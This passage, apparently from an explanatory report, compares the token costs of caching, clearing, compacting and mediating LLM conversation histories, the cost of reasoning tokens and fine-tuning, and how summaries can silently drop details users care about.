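If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones, keeping a cached history of 100,000 tokens costs as much as 10,000 uncached tokens on every further request. Clearing the older half costs as much as 62,500 on the next request and 5,000 on each one after that, so it saves money only from the twelfth request onward. With Opus 5.5's cheaper cache, the savings start at the twenty-fifth request, and with Fable 5.1's, at the fiftieth. As cached tokens get cheaper, saving money becomes a weaker reason to clear the history, and a developer who clears it to reduce drift has to justify that by the quality of the replies.

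Compaction pays off sooner because it leaves so few tokens in the context. In Anthropic's example, a summary of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens replaces about 100,000. Reading the history from the cache and writing a 2,500-token summary, at five times the input price, costs as much as 22,500 input tokens. The application recovers this cost by the third request. The shortest summaries are therefore the cheapest, but they are also the most likely to lose something the user said.

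Anthropic's automatic compaction can also make the user wait longer for a reply, because Claude writes the summary during an ordinary request. The version that runs in the background avoids this delay but requires more work from the developer.

A mediator that rewrites the user's request at every turn costs much more. In the 50-turn conversation, having the mediator read the full history would cost 92,500 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. If each rewritten request had 500 tokens, writing them would cost another 125,000, and having the assistant read them would add 25,000. The total of 242,500 is more than two and a half times the cost of sending the full history. Using the mediator only when the conversation seems to have gone wrong could save money.

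### The cost of reasoning and training

Reasoning usually costs more than any of these changes to the history. Providers bill reasoning tokens as output, and OpenAI says its models may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Generating 2,000 before each of 50 replies would cost as much as 500,000 input tokens, over five times the price of reading the full history from GPT-6 Astra's cache. Even 370 per reply would cost as much as reading the cached history.

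If a model's old reasoning stays in the context, it is billed again as input. In the same example, each turn would add 2,500 tokens instead of 500, and reading the history would cost five times as much. The context would also pass 100,000 tokens, the default point at which Anthropic's clearing starts. Without the reasoning, it would stay well below that point. A remedy that works through reasoning can therefore make an application summarize or clear the conversation sooner.

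Training adds no computation to each conversation, but the developer has to do it in advance. The published methods need little computation on small models. CCOPD took about 132 GPU-hours. To train against inertia, Wan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of actions for each game and adjusted only 0.4% of the model's parameters. Qwen3-8B's scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the training did not measurably damage those abilities.

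These costs would be much higher for a frontier model, and nobody has published figures for one. The data may be harder to obtain than the computing power, since most of the methods need either an answer key or a clean version of every conversation. A developer also has to repeat the training for each new model. Companies that rent a closed model usually can't train it this way, so they can only manage its context and adjust whatever reasoning settings the provider offers.

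### What users lose without seeing it

Besides adding expense, summarizing a conversation can lose details that matter to the user. For example, a user might mention early on that their father has died, and much later ask for help planning a family holiday. If the model summarized the conversation in between and kept only the user's tasks, it might ask whether the father is coming. The user would consider this a failure, but a test of task accuracy wouldn't detect it. The summary could also omit a promise the model made, such as agreeing to stop suggesting a particular treatment.

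Users often can't tell that text has been removed from the model's context. With Anthropic's clearing, the application keeps its own complete copy of the conversation, so a user may scroll through text that the model can no longer read. Anthropic reports the number of cleared results and tokens to the developer, who decides whether to tell the user. With OpenAI's encrypted compaction, the developer can't read the result to check whether an instruction was kept, and would have to test this by asking the model.

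If the summary is readable, an application could show it to the user for correction before continuing. The user could then delete a guess that the model had recorded as a fact, or restore an omitted instruction not to delete anything. This would take some of the user's time at every compaction, and many people would probably approve the summary without reading it.
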